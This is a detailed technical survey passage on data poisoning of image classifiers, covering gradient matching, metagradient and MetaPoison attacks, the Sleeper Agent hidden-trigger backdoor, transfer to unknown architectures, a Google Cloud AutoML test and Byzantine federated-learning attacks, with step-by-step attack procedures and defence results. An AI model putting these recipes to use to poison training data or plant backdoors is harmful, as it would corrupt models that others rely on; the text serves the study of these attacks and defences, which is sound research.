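In adversarial training, the victim alters each training image, within a small bound, to maximize the model's loss, and then takes the gradient step on the altered image. Victims do this to make the model resist manipulated inputs at test time. Adversarial training also disrupts gradient matching, because the victim computes gradients on images that differ from the ones the attacker prepared.

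Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack by using an adversarially trained network as the surrogate and adding a term to the objective that favors poisons with a high loss. If a poison's loss is already close to the highest value within the victim's bound, the victim's alteration should change the poison, and thus its gradient, only slightly. The table compares success rates on ResNet-18 with ε = 16, for victims who trained adversarially and could alter each pixel by at most 2.

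| Dataset and training | Poison share | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 4% | 95% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 4% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 0.5% | 32.5% | 97.5% |

The attacker thus has to guess which kind of training the victim will use. The poison shares are also large. Tiny ImageNet has 500 training images per class and all the poisons come from one class, so at a share of 0.5% the attacker has altered every image in that class.

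The attack's success also depended on how long the victim trained. Zhang and colleagues trained victims for different periods on one set of CIFAR-10 poisons that made up 1% of the training data. None of the victims misclassified the target after 40 epochs, 62.5% did after 60, and all did after 80. In the longer runs, accuracy on manipulated test images had begun to decline, a sign of overfitting.

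### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Gradient matching, the original attack, still works well against undefended victims. In the *SAGE* experiments, published in 2026, it succeeded with 500 poisons in 75% of trials at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 16 and 100% at ε = 22. Geiping and colleagues had reported 45% at ε = 8 on a benchmark of 100 cases. *SAGE* follows that benchmark's protocol but uses only 20 trials per setting, so chance could account for some of the difference. Five data-filtering methods reduced the success rates to between 0% and 60%.

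Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, argue that average success rates hide large differences between targets. They attacked 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, trying each of the nine wrong labels, and trained eight victims per attack with 1% of the training data poisoned. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks fooled all eight victims and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

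To predict which targets would be hard to attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and counted how often they classified each test image correctly across all networks and epochs. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the aeroplanes with the highest counts and 94% of the time on those with the lowest. Some of the low-count images may have needed little, if any, poisoning. Across all ten classes, the clean network already gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of image and wrong label that Xu and colleagues examined.

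The differences can be larger when the attacker has fewer poisons. For photographs of dogs at a poison share of 1%, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time for both easy and hard images. At 0.1%, it succeeded against 66% of victims for the easy images and 26% for the hard ones.

Xu and colleagues also measured how far a clean network must move along the attacker's gradient, in one step, before it gives the target the attacker's label. For eight of the ten classes, all but cats and horses, the distance was shorter for the wrong label that was easiest to induce than for the hardest one. They then calculated Lu and colleagues' threshold τ for the network after that step. The averages were between 0.04% and 0.34%, far below the thresholds for ruined classifiers, because the network still fits the clean data well after the step, as a backdoored network does.

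The count of correct labels did not predict attack success on Tiny ImageNet. For one pair of classes, with 0.05% of the training data poisoned, gradient matching succeeded 66% of the time against the images with the highest counts and 25% against those with the lowest, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 images per class are too few for the clean networks to learn the classes properly, which would make the counts unreliable.

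## Choosing poisons by their effect on the whole training run

Gradient matching fits the poisons to one fixed set of parameters, usually those of a network that has finished training on clean data. Even in a linear regression with two parameters, a poison whose gradient points in the direction the attacker wants at one point in training can leave the attacker worse off at the end.

Suppose the victim predicts w · x, trains with the loss ½(w · x − y)² and starts at w = (0, 0). Every clean sample has the label 0. The two features are uncorrelated, and their mean squares over the clean samples are 1 and 0.1. The attacker wants the model to output 1 for the input (2, −1), and adds one poison with input (1, 1) and label 1 per hundred clean samples. At the start, the attacker's gradient is (−2, 1) and the poison's is (−1, −1). Their inner product is 1, so the poison looks helpful to the attacker.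 With a learning rate of η = 1, the first step lowers the attacker's loss from 0.5 to 0.490. By the third step the loss has risen above 0.5, and it ends at 0.575.

The clean samples hold back the first parameter ten times as strongly as the second, so the first, whose growth helps the attacker, stops growing almost at once, while the second, whose growth hurts the attacker, keeps growing for dozens of steps. With the label −1, the same point raises the attacker's loss to 0.510 at the first step but lowers it to 0.431 by the end of training. Choosing the label by gradient alignment at the starting parameters would therefore have given the wrong one.

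### The derivative through training

To choose correctly, the attacker needs to know how a small change to a poison changes the attacker's loss at the end of training. For plain gradient descent with T steps on the whole dataset, this derivative is

dL_attacker(θ_T)/dx = −η · Σₜ g_attackerᵀ · [(I − ηH) for each later step, multiplied together] · Mₜ

Here x is the poison and g_attacker is the gradient of the attacker's loss at the final parameters. Mₜ measures how quickly each entry of the training gradient at step t changes as each feature of x changes. The bracket, which also appears in the formula for how long one contribution lasts, carries that change forward to the end of training. Researchers call the whole derivative a hypergradient or a metagradient.

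Gradient matching keeps only one term of this sum. It drops the bracket, takes both gradients at the same fixed parameters, and corrects for their lengths.

The attacker can calculate the sum by working backwards from the end of training, without building any of the large matrices. They start with a list of numbers, a, equal to g_attacker. At each earlier step they subtract η · aᵀMₜ from a running total, then replace a with a − ηHa. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that products such as Ha need only two ordinary gradients, one at θ and one at θ + ha, where h is a small number. Subtracting the first gradient from the second and dividing by h gives approximately Ha.

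The harder part is that the calculation needs the parameters from every step of training, in reverse order. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, and the main methods differ in how they avoid doing so.

### Implicit differentiation and influence functions

If training has fully converged, the attacker can ignore how the victim got there. The full training gradient is zero at the final parameters θ*, and it must still be zero at the new final parameters after a small change to a poison. Differentiating this condition gives

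H · dθ*/dx + M = 0

and therefore

dL_attacker/dx = −g_attackerᵀ · H⁻¹ · M

where H and M are both taken at θ*. This is implicit differentiation. It agrees with the longer sum when the curvature stays constant, because η times the sum of all the powers of (I − ηH) equals H⁻¹ if every curvature lies between 0 and 2/η. In the regression example, the terms for the second parameter are 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on. They add up to 10, which is one divided by the curvature of 0.1.

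Influence functions use the same inverse to estimate what happens if the victim gives a sample slightly more weight. Adding a weight δ changes the attacker's loss by about

−δ · g_attackerᵀ · H⁻¹ · g_sample

The influence formula has H⁻¹ where the formula for a single training step has the learning rate. For the poison at (1, 1) with label 1, it predicts that the attacker's loss will rise by 0.08, and the actual rise is 0.075. An attacker can use influence functions to decide which existing samples to copy or remove, and implicit differentiation to decide how to change a sample's features.

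Both methods need the training gradient to be zero and H to have an inverse. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that earlier attacks had used implicit differentiation only on learners with convex objectives, where every point with a zero gradient is a global minimum. They also warn that the result may be inaccurate if the victim stops training too early.

Deep networks rarely meet these conditions. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so the parameters can move in many directions with almost no effect on the predictions for those images. If the loss has no curvature in some direction, H⁻¹ doesn't exist. The formula gives an infinite effect for a poison in that direction, although a real run of T steps adds up only T contributions. Weight decay adds a little curvature in these directions, but the victim may stop training long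 before the parameters settle along them.

Storing H for ResNet-18 would take roughly 480 terabytes at four bytes per entry, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. An attacker can avoid storing or inverting H by searching for a list v that satisfies Hv = g_attacker, using products like Ha above. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) instead approximates the curvature with much smaller matrices for each layer. One of its tests poisons MNIST with a generator, a network that turns random noise into poisoned samples.

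Implicit differentiation also can't account for parts of training that affect the optimizer's path but don't appear in the training loss. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* gives the learning rate as an example. The formula contains no derivative with respect to it, even though a different learning rate can lead a deep network to a different model.

### Reversing the training steps

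Muñoz-González and colleagues drop the requirement that training must converge. In back-gradient optimisation, the attacker trains for a limited number of steps and keeps only the last parameters. The attacker then runs the backward calculation, recovering each earlier set of parameters by undoing the victim's update:

θₜ₋₁ = θₜ + η · (training gradient at θₜ)

The time needed grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the memory needed doesn't grow at all.

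For plain gradient descent, this reversal is only approximate, because the victim took the original step using the gradient at θₜ₋₁. Suppose the loss is ½θ² and η = 0.1. A forward step takes θ from 1 to 0.9, but the reverse step returns it only to 0.99. After 100 steps forward and 100 back, the attacker recovers only 37% of the starting value. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe gradient descent with a fixed step size as exactly reversible, but the later metagradient paper says it isn't, and this example supports the later paper.

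Momentum makes exact reversal of training possible in principle, because the stored velocity shows how far the last step moved the parameters. But undoing the velocity's decay magnifies rounding errors. With a decay factor of 0.9, an error in the velocity can grow nearly 38,000-fold over 100 reversed steps.

The attack still worked on small models. Muñoz-González and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's whole training set of only 100 samples and started each poison as a mislabeled copy of a training sample. They adjusted one poison at a time, using 80 to 200 training steps for each backward calculation. With 15% of the training data poisoned, the error rose to as much as 30% for linear spam filters and 25% for a network with ten hidden units.

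On handwritten digits, poisons making up less than 6% of the training data nearly doubled the error of a logistic regression model, while random label changes did much less damage. In another test, the attacker wanted the model to classify eights as threes. Poisons making up less than 4% of the training data raised the error on eights from about 20% to 50%, and the error on threes rose only slightly.

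### Two steps from many networks

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) reports that the back-gradient attack did not carry over to larger networks. Its own method shortens the calculation much further, differentiating through only two training steps, but repeats this from networks at many stages of training. Huang and colleagues found that poisons made with a single surrogate network fitted its parameters at a particular epoch too closely and failed to influence newly initialised victims.

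The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Train 24 networks on clean data and stop each at a different epoch, from 0 to 23.
2. Copy each network and train the copy for two steps on the clean and poisoned data.
3. Average the attacker's loss over the 24 copies and differentiate it with respect to the poisons' pixels.
4. Adjust the poisons to lower this average, and move any change that exceeds the permitted limits back within them.
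5. Discard the copies and train each original network for one more epoch on clean data. Give any network that has reached the last epoch new random parameters.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the attack has made 60 adjustments.

Huang and colleagues give several reasons for looking only two training steps ahead. They cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the error from cutting the calculation short falls exponentially as the number of steps grows. They also note that numerical errors build up with each step, and that an exact derivative for one initialisation and one data order may suit only that run.

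How fast the truncation error falls depends on the curvature. In the regression example, only about a fifth of the poison's eventual effect on the second parameter appears within two steps. A two-step calculation started from any stage of training would still choose the label 1, even though 1 gives the attacker a higher final loss than −1. Three steps would be enough to choose −1. Averaging over stages keeps the poisons from fitting one moment too closely, but it can't reveal an effect that takes more than two steps to appear.

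The repeated look-ahead is expensive. Geiping and colleagues count the cost in epochs of ordinary training:

- three steps (two with poisons and one clean), each about as costly as an epoch
- twice the work to differentiate through them
- 60 adjustments of the poisons
- 24 networks

The product is 8,640. Adding 253 epochs to prepare the networks brings the total to 8,893. The 253 should be 276, the sum of the numbers from 0 to 23, which makes the total 8,916. This method also counts the clean step twice, although the attacker doesn't differentiate through it. Counting that step once reduces the total to 7,476, which is still about 37 times the 200 epochs that Huang and colleagues used to train each victim.

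They report that making 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 took about six GPU-hours in total, a figure kept low by their small network. Gradient matching needs far less work. If the poisons are 1% of the training images, eight searches of 250 adjustments each process at most as many images as 20 epochs of training, even when every adjustment covers all the poisons.

### Differentiating through the full run

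An attacker can instead keep the full run, store the training state at a few points, and recompute the rest when needed. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues do this in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* with an algorithm called REPLAY. REPLAY first trains the model, saving the parameters and optimiser state at the start of each of k equal segments. It then returns to the last segment, trains through it again, and divides it into k smaller segments in the same way. When a segment is short enough to hold in memory, REPLAY runs the backward calculation through it, deletes it, and moves to the one before.

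For a run of T steps, REPLAY stores on the order of k · log_k(T) states and does 1 + log_k(T) times the ordinary amount of training. With T = 4,096 and k = 8, it stores about 32 states instead of 4,096 and does five training runs instead of one. For ResNet-18, the parameters alone would take up about 1.4 gigabytes instead of 180. On top of this, the backward calculation has to differentiate the victim's gradients, which takes two to three times as many operations as computing them. The attacker must also fix the order of the data, the augmentation and all other randomness so that repeating the training produces the same parameters.

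The table compares the work needed for one adjustment of the poisons.

| Method | What the attacker differentiates | Main assumption | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Poison gradient at one set of parameters | The alignment lasts through training | A pass over the poisons, differentiated again |
| Implicit differentiation | Condition for a zero training gradient | Training converges and H has an inverse | A full training run, then a large set of linear equations |
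| Back-gradient optimisation | A shortened run | The attacker can reverse the steps | The shortened run, forwards and backwards |
| MetaPoison | Two steps from each of 24 networks | Early effects predict later ones | About 144 epochs, by Geiping and colleagues' count |
| Metagradient descent | Every step of the run | Training is repeatable and changes smoothly with the data | 1 + log_k(T) training runs, plus differentiation |

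An exact derivative can still be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the derivatives were often infinite and generally didn't help to improve the data. A derivative describes only the effect of very small changes, so if the final model changes erratically with its training data, it is a poor guide to what happens when the attacker changes a pixel by a useful amount.

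They therefore looked for training procedures that respond more smoothly. To test one, they trained a network three times, first on the original data, then with a small random change to 1,000 images, and then with twice that change. If the first and second halves of the change move most parameters in the same direction, the procedure scores high on what they call metasmoothness. Wider networks scored higher, as did networks with batch normalisation before each nonlinear unit and a smaller final output. The smoothest procedures were nearly as accurate as the best ones, and their derivatives were much more useful for changing the model's loss.

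### The metagradient attack on CIFAR-10

Engstrom and colleagues used this method to lower a classifier's overall accuracy. They split CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training images, 10,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. The attacker could alter the pixels and labels of 1,000 training images, or 2.5%. Pixel values had to stay within the valid range for an image, with no other limit on how much they changed.

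At each round, the researchers trained a new, randomly initialized network for 12 epochs, with the data in a new random order. They used REPLAY to find how each pixel and label affected the final loss on a batch of validation images. They then changed each pixel and label by a fixed amount in the direction that raised this loss, and returned any invalid values to the permitted range.

Corrupting one training image in 40 lowered test accuracy from about 92% to 78%, which is below the 83% that a far simpler network, with a single layer, reaches when trained on clean images. Gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point when it corrupted the same share of images.

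The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of differentiating through training. Engstrom and colleagues attribute gradient cancelling's poor result to their requirement that pixels stay in the valid range. But in Lu and colleagues' tests on MNIST with a poison ratio of 3%, gradient cancelling still did about half or more of its damage under this restriction. The restriction would have to reduce the damage far more on CIFAR-10 to explain the whole gap between the poor result and the 13.7 points that Lu and colleagues reported there. The network and the length of training also differed, and either may have contributed.

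The two attacks also differ in what they can do to labels. Gradient cancelling, as Lu and colleagues designed it, doesn't change them. The metagradient attack can turn a label into a mixture, such as 60% cat and 40% dog, which a contributor couldn't submit to an ordinary dataset with one label per example. Engstrom and colleagues don't measure how much of the damage comes from the labels. Their experiment is strong evidence that a small number of unrestricted samples can do serious damage, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do with clean labels and nearly invisible changes.

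### Adding the risk of detection to the objective

Differentiating through training also lets the attacker pursue more than one aim at once. In the 2026 attack on regression models by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, the attacker's objective rewards raising the model's error and penalises poisons that would look suspicious when checked against a model trained on clean data. The penalty depends directly on the poisons, so its derivative is easy to calculate. The model's error depends on them only through the trained parameters, so the researchers differentiate backwards through a shortened training run.

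As the attacker gives more weight to avoiding detection, the poisons move closer to the clean data and each does less damage, but filtering them often hurts the model more than it helps. Once the poison share passed about 15%, some defences made the model worse even against attacks designed only to do damage.

The attacker didn't need to know which defence the victim would use. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed the poisons against an undefended model, and they still got past several defences that look for points with large errors or unusual gradients. The defences also did poorly with neural networks, and on the loan data they did worse with neural networks than with linear models.

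The researchers' own defence, BayesClean, rejects points that lie too far outside the range its model predicts. It worked better than most alternatives when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned. A defence with access to a small set of trusted samples also did well on most of the datasets.

These attacks may not be the strongest possible. The attacker's problem generally isn't convex, even when the victim's training problem is, so following the derivative may lead to a set of poisons that no small change can improve, but a very different set would work better.

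### What the attacker still has to guess

Each derivative through training is specific to one run, and the attacker does not know which run the victim will carry out. The attacker can account for random initial parameters and batch orders by averaging over many simulated runs. Huang and colleagues do this with their 24 networks, and Engstrom and colleagues draw a new run at every round. More runs make the average more reliable but require more compute.

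Averaging helps only if the simulated runs resemble the victim's. When Engstrom and colleagues put their poisons into the training set of a standard network, without the changes that made training smoother, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This drop was about four points smaller than the one with those changes, even though the dataset and task were the same.

More detailed simulations also require more knowledge. An attacker who differentiates through training needs the victim's clean samples or a good substitute, because the curvature of the loss on clean data enters the formula at every step. But simulating more training steps doesn't guarantee a better attack. Gradient matching, which doesn't need the clean samples, fooled about twice as many ResNet-18 victims as MetaPoison did, though the comparison may have favoured gradient matching.

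An attacker who knew everything except when the victim will stop training still couldn't be sure which poison would work best. In the regression example, the label 1 is better for the attacker if the victim stops after one or two steps, and −1 is better if training continues. An attacker who can't predict this might put the poison at (1, 0) with the label 1 instead, which lowers the attacker's loss to 0.480 at the first step and keeps it there for the rest of training. The poison at (1, 1) with the label −1 lowers the loss further, to 0.431, but only if the victim trains for long enough.

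## Poisons made on one model and learned by another

An attacker who optimises poisons on a surrogate model has tested them only on gradients that the surrogate produces. The victim's gradients can differ from these in four ways:

- **Parameters.** The victim starts from other random values and passes through thousands of parameter settings, whereas gradient matching uses only one.
- **Images.** The victim may shift, crop or mirror each poison before computing its gradient.
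- **Batches.** The attacker aligns the average gradient of all the poisons, but the victim meets them a few at a time, in random order.
- **Architecture.** The victim's network may have different layers, and so a different set of parameters.

The attacker needs the poison's gradient on the victim's network to point towards the gradient of the attacker's loss on that same network. The poison's gradient doesn't need to be the same on the victim's network as on the network it was made on. If the two architectures differ, the gradients can't be equal, because they have different numbers of entries.

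### Random starts and random batches

In Geiping and colleagues' test without augmentation, each victim differed from the model used to make the poisons only in its initial parameters and random batches. With 1% of the data poisoned and ε = 16, the poisons fooled all 80 victims.

Huang and colleagues needed 24 staggered surrogates to reach newly initialised victims, so gradient matching evidently depends less on the surrogate's exact parameters.

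On ImageNet, the attack fooled eight of ten victims even though the poisons rarely shared a batch. With 0.05% of the images poisoned and random batches of 128, only about one batch in 16 contains any poison, and usually just one. This could have weakened the attack, because a poison alone in its batch pushes the model along its own gradient, which may be far from the average that the attacker aligned. If the parameters move little between one poison and the next, though, the separate pushes add up to roughly that average. Geiping and colleagues changed the batches and the initial parameters together, so their tests can't show which change weakens the attack more.

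### Augmented images

In the CIFAR-10 tests, victims who used augmentation shifted each image by up to four pixels in each direction and mirrored it half the time, which gives 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 versions of every image. Over 40 epochs, such a victim trains on the unaltered version of only about one poison in five.

Simulating these changes while designing the poisons raised the attack's success rate from 32.5% to 91.25%. Geiping and colleagues also designed poisons on eight networks at once without simulating augmentation, which gave 78.75%. Their results table marks this test with a cross, meaning that the victims did not augment their data, but the cross is probably a misprint. The caption presents simulated augmentation as a replacement for the eight networks, which makes sense only if the victims did augment. If they did not, the eight networks did worse than the single network, which succeeded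 every time against such victims. If the cross is a misprint, using eight networks recovered most of the success lost to augmentation, but took much more computation than simulating the shifts.

Ordinary training practice weakened older attacks more. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) re-created the original tests of four attacks, then changed one feature of the setup at a time. Training with stochastic gradient descent, augmentation and standard rescaling of the inputs cut feature collision's success rate from 92% to 51%, and that of a clean-label backdoor attack from 86% to 1%. Few victims would give up augmentation, since it raised ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from 87% to 95%.

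The target image can change too. An attacker who prepares poisons from one photograph of a suitcase can't count on the airport's camera producing an identical image. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target at test time, feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time.

### Retraining the surrogate on the poisons

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) uses gradient matching to plant a backdoor whose trigger appears in no training image. It computes the attacker's gradient from many images, so the attack doesn't rely on one photograph. The attacker's loss is the average loss on images of one class, say dogs, with a small colourful patch added and the label "cat". The poisons are slightly altered pictures of cats without the patch. After training, the victim should recognise ordinary dogs but classify dogs with the patch as cats.

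Souri and colleagues argue that poisons made on a fixed surrogate may overfit to a network that has trained only on clean data, whereas the victim trains on the poisons. For example, the victim may fit the poisons in a way that doesn't help the attacker, as when Shafahi and colleagues' network moved a poisoned frog's features back among those of other frogs. The attacker can't see this happen on a surrogate that has never trained on the poisons.

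*Sleeper Agent* therefore retrains the surrogate while the attack is still in progress:

1. Train the surrogate on clean data.
2. Choose the images of the attacker's class that have the longest gradients on this surrogate, and give each a random change within the bound.
3. Make 50 adjustments to the poisons by gradient matching.
4. Train the surrogate for 40 epochs on the full dataset, including the current poisons.
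5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the surrogate has retrained four times, then make the last 50 adjustments.

The choice of images in step 2 helps because gradient matching ignores gradient length. The table gives the share of patched images that ResNet-18 victims assigned to the attacker's class, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and ε = 16.

| Images the attacker poisons | Surrogate stays fixed | Surrogate retrains four times |
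|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 34% | 59% |
| Longest gradients | 63% | 85% |

Retraining added more than 20 percentage points in both rows. With the images that had the longest gradients, the success rate was 71% after retraining twice and 86% after retraining eight times, only slightly more than after retraining four times. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, retraining twice doubled the success rate from 22% to 44%.

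An attacker could instead use a similar amount of training on more surrogates. Four networks with different random starts and no retraining gave 75% after about 160 epochs in total, compared with 85% for one network retrained four times over about 200 epochs. The evidence is modest because the standard errors are between four and six points, but it suggests that learning how a network responds to the poisons helps at least as much as sampling more starting points. Doing both gave 88%.

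Souri and colleagues also tracked the cosine similarity between the poison gradient and the attacker's gradient during the victims' training. It was much higher for poisons made with both retraining and image selection than for those made with neither. This supports the idea that the two techniques work by improving alignment on the victim, although the measurement doesn't separate their effects.

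### Another architecture

Schwarzschild and colleagues designed a benchmark for comparing attacks. The attacker has a ResNet-18 and may alter 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with ε = 8. The victims train from scratch, and each result is an average over 100 trials. Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on this benchmark with different sets of surrogates.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victims | MobileNet-V2 victims | VGG11 victims |
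|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

When Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the attack themselves with one surrogate, they got the same results for ResNet-18 and VGG11 but only 25% for MobileNet-V2. Each model had 100 trials, so chance could explain much of that difference.

Adding more ResNet-18s did not improve the attack on VGG11, so using different random starts can't replace using different architectures. VGG11 can still be poisoned, since poisons made on the mixed set of surrogates succeeded against it more than four times as often as those made on one ResNet-18. But the mixed set included two VGG11 networks, so this result doesn't show how well the attack works on an architecture the attacker hasn't guessed.

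Souri and colleagues did test that case, with ε = 16 and the backdoor attack.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victims | MobileNet-V2 victims | VGG11 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network of the victim's architecture, retrained | 85% | 73% | 75% |
| One ResNet-18, retrained | 85% | 29% | 32% |
| Four networks of the other two architectures, not retrained | 63% | 42% | 55% |
| Six networks of all three architectures, not retrained | 68% | 67% | 85% |

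A varied set of surrogates thus recovered a good part of the loss, even when none of them had the victim's architecture. But the variety can make the poisons less effective when the attacker knows the victim's network. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this with 250 feature-collision poisons in a fine-tuning dataset of 2,500 images. Designing the poisons on several architectures raised their success rate from 17% to 69% on networks the attacker hadn't been given, but lowered it from 93% to 79% on the known network.

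De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) note in *Have You Poisoned My Data?* that poisoning is considerably more effective when the victim fine-tunes a pretrained network. This advantage depends on the attacker knowing which network the victim will use. In the benchmark's fine-tuning test on CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the victim used the attacker's own feature extractor and 8.5% when the victim's extractor had a different architecture.

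### A test on Google Cloud AutoML

Google's Cloud AutoML service trains an image classifier on the images a customer uploads, without revealing the architecture or the training procedure. An attacker therefore faces all four kinds of mismatch. Huang and colleagues were the first to poison a model on the service, using CIFAR-10.

Geiping and colleagues repeated the test with ImageNet. They made poisons on a downloaded ResNet-18, intending to make models trained on them classify a photograph of an otter as a Labrador retriever. They poisoned 0.1% of the images and allowed changes of up to 32 brightness levels, twice the largest bound in most of their other experiments. The service limited the upload to a million images, so they sent at most 950 per class and had the service train five models.

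"Labrador retriever" was the most probable label for the otter in one of the five models, and among the five most probable in all of them. By the standard Geiping and colleagues use elsewhere, this is one success in five. The top-five result suggests that the poisons pushed every model in the intended direction, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how high a model trained on clean data would rank "Labrador retriever" for the same picture. The test shows that an attack on an unknown commercial system can work, but with only one target, it gives little idea of how often.

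### Why poisons transfer at all

Suppose two networks are identical except for the order of their hidden units. A picture's gradient has the same entries on both networks but in different places, so the two gradients may look unrelated. The inner product of a poison's gradient with the target's gradient is still the same on both networks, because it sums the same products in a different order. A poison whose gradient aligns with the target's on one network therefore also aligns with it on the other.

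In a linear layer, the inner product of two samples' gradients depends only on the inner products between their inputs and between their output gradients. If networks trained on the same photographs come to treat the same pictures as alike, these similarities should roughly carry over from one network to another, and so should the alignment between the gradients. This could happen even though networks that start from different random parameters don't end up as exact reorderings of each other. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that small changes to a picture will affect a ResNet and a VGG network in the same way.

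When Geiping and colleagues examined a victim's features, the poisons were distributed like clean images of their own class and did not collide with the target image. This suggests that poisons don't transfer between networks by coming to resemble the target, even though a poison identical to the target would match the attacker's gradient on every network.

Geiping and colleagues also cite earlier research on evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters an input to fool an already trained model. In that research, attacks kept more of their effect on a second model when the two models' gradients were well aligned. Those gradients are taken with respect to the input and have one entry per pixel on any network, so researchers can compare them directly across architectures. Parameter gradients can't be compared this way, and Geiping and colleagues claim only that alignment "appears to be a useful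 metric" for poisoning.

Similarity between networks also can't be the whole explanation, because it would be the same in both directions. In Souri and colleagues' tests, poisons made on VGG11 succeeded against ResNet-18 57% of the time, while those made on ResNet-18 succeeded against VGG11 only 32% of the time. ResNet-18 is somewhat easier to poison. When the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim, poisons succeeded ten percentage points more often against ResNet-18 than against VGG11, but that difference is much smaller than the 25-point gap between the two directions. The choice of surrogate may matter in ways that an attacker can discover only by trying several.

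## Poisoned data compared with gradients sent directly

In distributed training, many computers, called workers, train one model together. At each step, a server sends out the current parameters, each worker computes a gradient on its own data, and the server averages the gradients and updates the model. Federated learning works this way with data that stay on people's phones or in separate hospitals. The server receives only a list of numbers from each worker and can't easily tell whether the worker computed them from any data.

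An attacker who controls one worker and knows what the others will send can choose the average gradient. Suppose nine of ten workers send the gradient (1, 0) and the attacker wants the average to be (0, −1). If the attacker sends (−9, −10), the ten gradients average (0, −1). *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* credits Blanchard and colleagues with proving in 2017 that one such worker is enough to ruin a model. Researchers call these workers Byzantine, after a 1982 paper about generals who cannot trust one another's messages.

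A data poisoner in the same position would need samples whose average gradient is (−9, −10). In linear regression with the squared loss, one sample with extreme values can produce this gradient. In the earlier logistic regression example, no data can produce it, because the first entry of any achievable gradient is at least −0.28.

The two attackers usually differ in timing as well. A dishonest worker sees the current model and can send a new gradient at every step, whereas a typical poisoner publishes data once, before training starts. A comparison that changes both the timing and whether the attacker supplies data or gradients can't show which difference matters.

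### The equivalence theorem

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in one kind of federated learning the two attackers can steer the model to the same places. In personalised federated learning, each user n trains a local model θₙ on their own data Dₙ, and a shared global model ρ links the local ones. Training minimises

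Σ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + c · Σ ‖ρ − θₙ‖²

where Lₙ is user n's training loss and c sets the strength of the link. Each user sends the server the gradient of their own link term with respect to ρ, which is 2c(ρ − θₙ). This gradient pulls the global model towards the user's local model, and the user's data affect it only by determining θₙ.

The theorem concerns an attacker who wants the global model to reach a chosen target. It states that suitable gradients can bring the model there if and only if, for any desired precision, some dataset can bring the best global model that close. It makes these assumptions:

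- A user who supplies enough data labelled by some model will, with high probability, end up with a local model very close to it, whatever data the others supply.
- Every user's loss is convex.
- The learning rate is constant.
- The attacker's gradients settle down to a fixed value, and each is one that some local model could produce.

Converting gradients into data takes two steps. Suppose ten honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 0, c is ½, and the attacker wants ρ = 1. At ρ = 1 the honest gradients add up to 10, so the attacker's gradients must settle at −10. A local model fixed at 11 would have the same effect, because its gradient there is 1 − 11 = −10. Convexity is needed because it ensures that a point where all the gradients cancel is a minimum of the total loss.

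The attacker then needs data that train their local model to the value 11. If the local loss is ½(θx − y)² summed over the samples, the attacker can use samples with x = 1 and y = 11. Ten of these samples bring the global model to 0.917, and a hundred bring it to 0.991. By the learning guarantee, more data will bring it as close to 1 as the attacker likes.

This is consistent with the threshold that Lu and colleagues found for logistic regression, even though Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that logistic regression satisfies their learning guarantee. The threshold limits what an attacker can do with a given number of poisoned samples, but in the theorem the attacker can supply any number. Each local loss is a sum, not an average, so every extra sample gives the attacker's data more weight.

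Attacking through data can be much harder than sending gradients directly. In linear regression, one poisoned sample is enough for any target, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label in proportion to the square of that number. Such a sample would be easy to spot. If the attacker keeps the inputs to an ordinary size, the number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of users.

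Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the conversion on a linear classifier for MNIST digits. There were ten honest users with 6,000 images each, and one attacker who wanted the global model to label every digit as the next one up. The attacker estimated the others' gradients from the last change in the global model, then sent the gradient that would move the model closest to the target. This attack worked, and so did one that used only data, with just 2,000 samples. The samples were random images rather than pictures of digits, and the researchers generated them near the boundaries between classes, where a label reveals the most about the model that assigned it.

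The gradient attack failed when the link term used the distance ‖ρ − θₙ‖ instead of its square. Each user's pull then has length at most c, however extreme their local model, so one attacker can't outweigh ten users who agree. The theorem still holds because the limit applies to both kinds of attacker.

The theorem also means that known limits on defences apply to data poisoning. If F of N users are dishonest, no algorithm can guarantee a global model closer to the honest users' average than F/(N − F) times the largest disagreement among the honest users. With 10 dishonest users in 100, this bound is a ninth of the largest disagreement. When honest users disagree, for example about which posts are abusive, a poisoner can pass for an honest user with unusual opinions.

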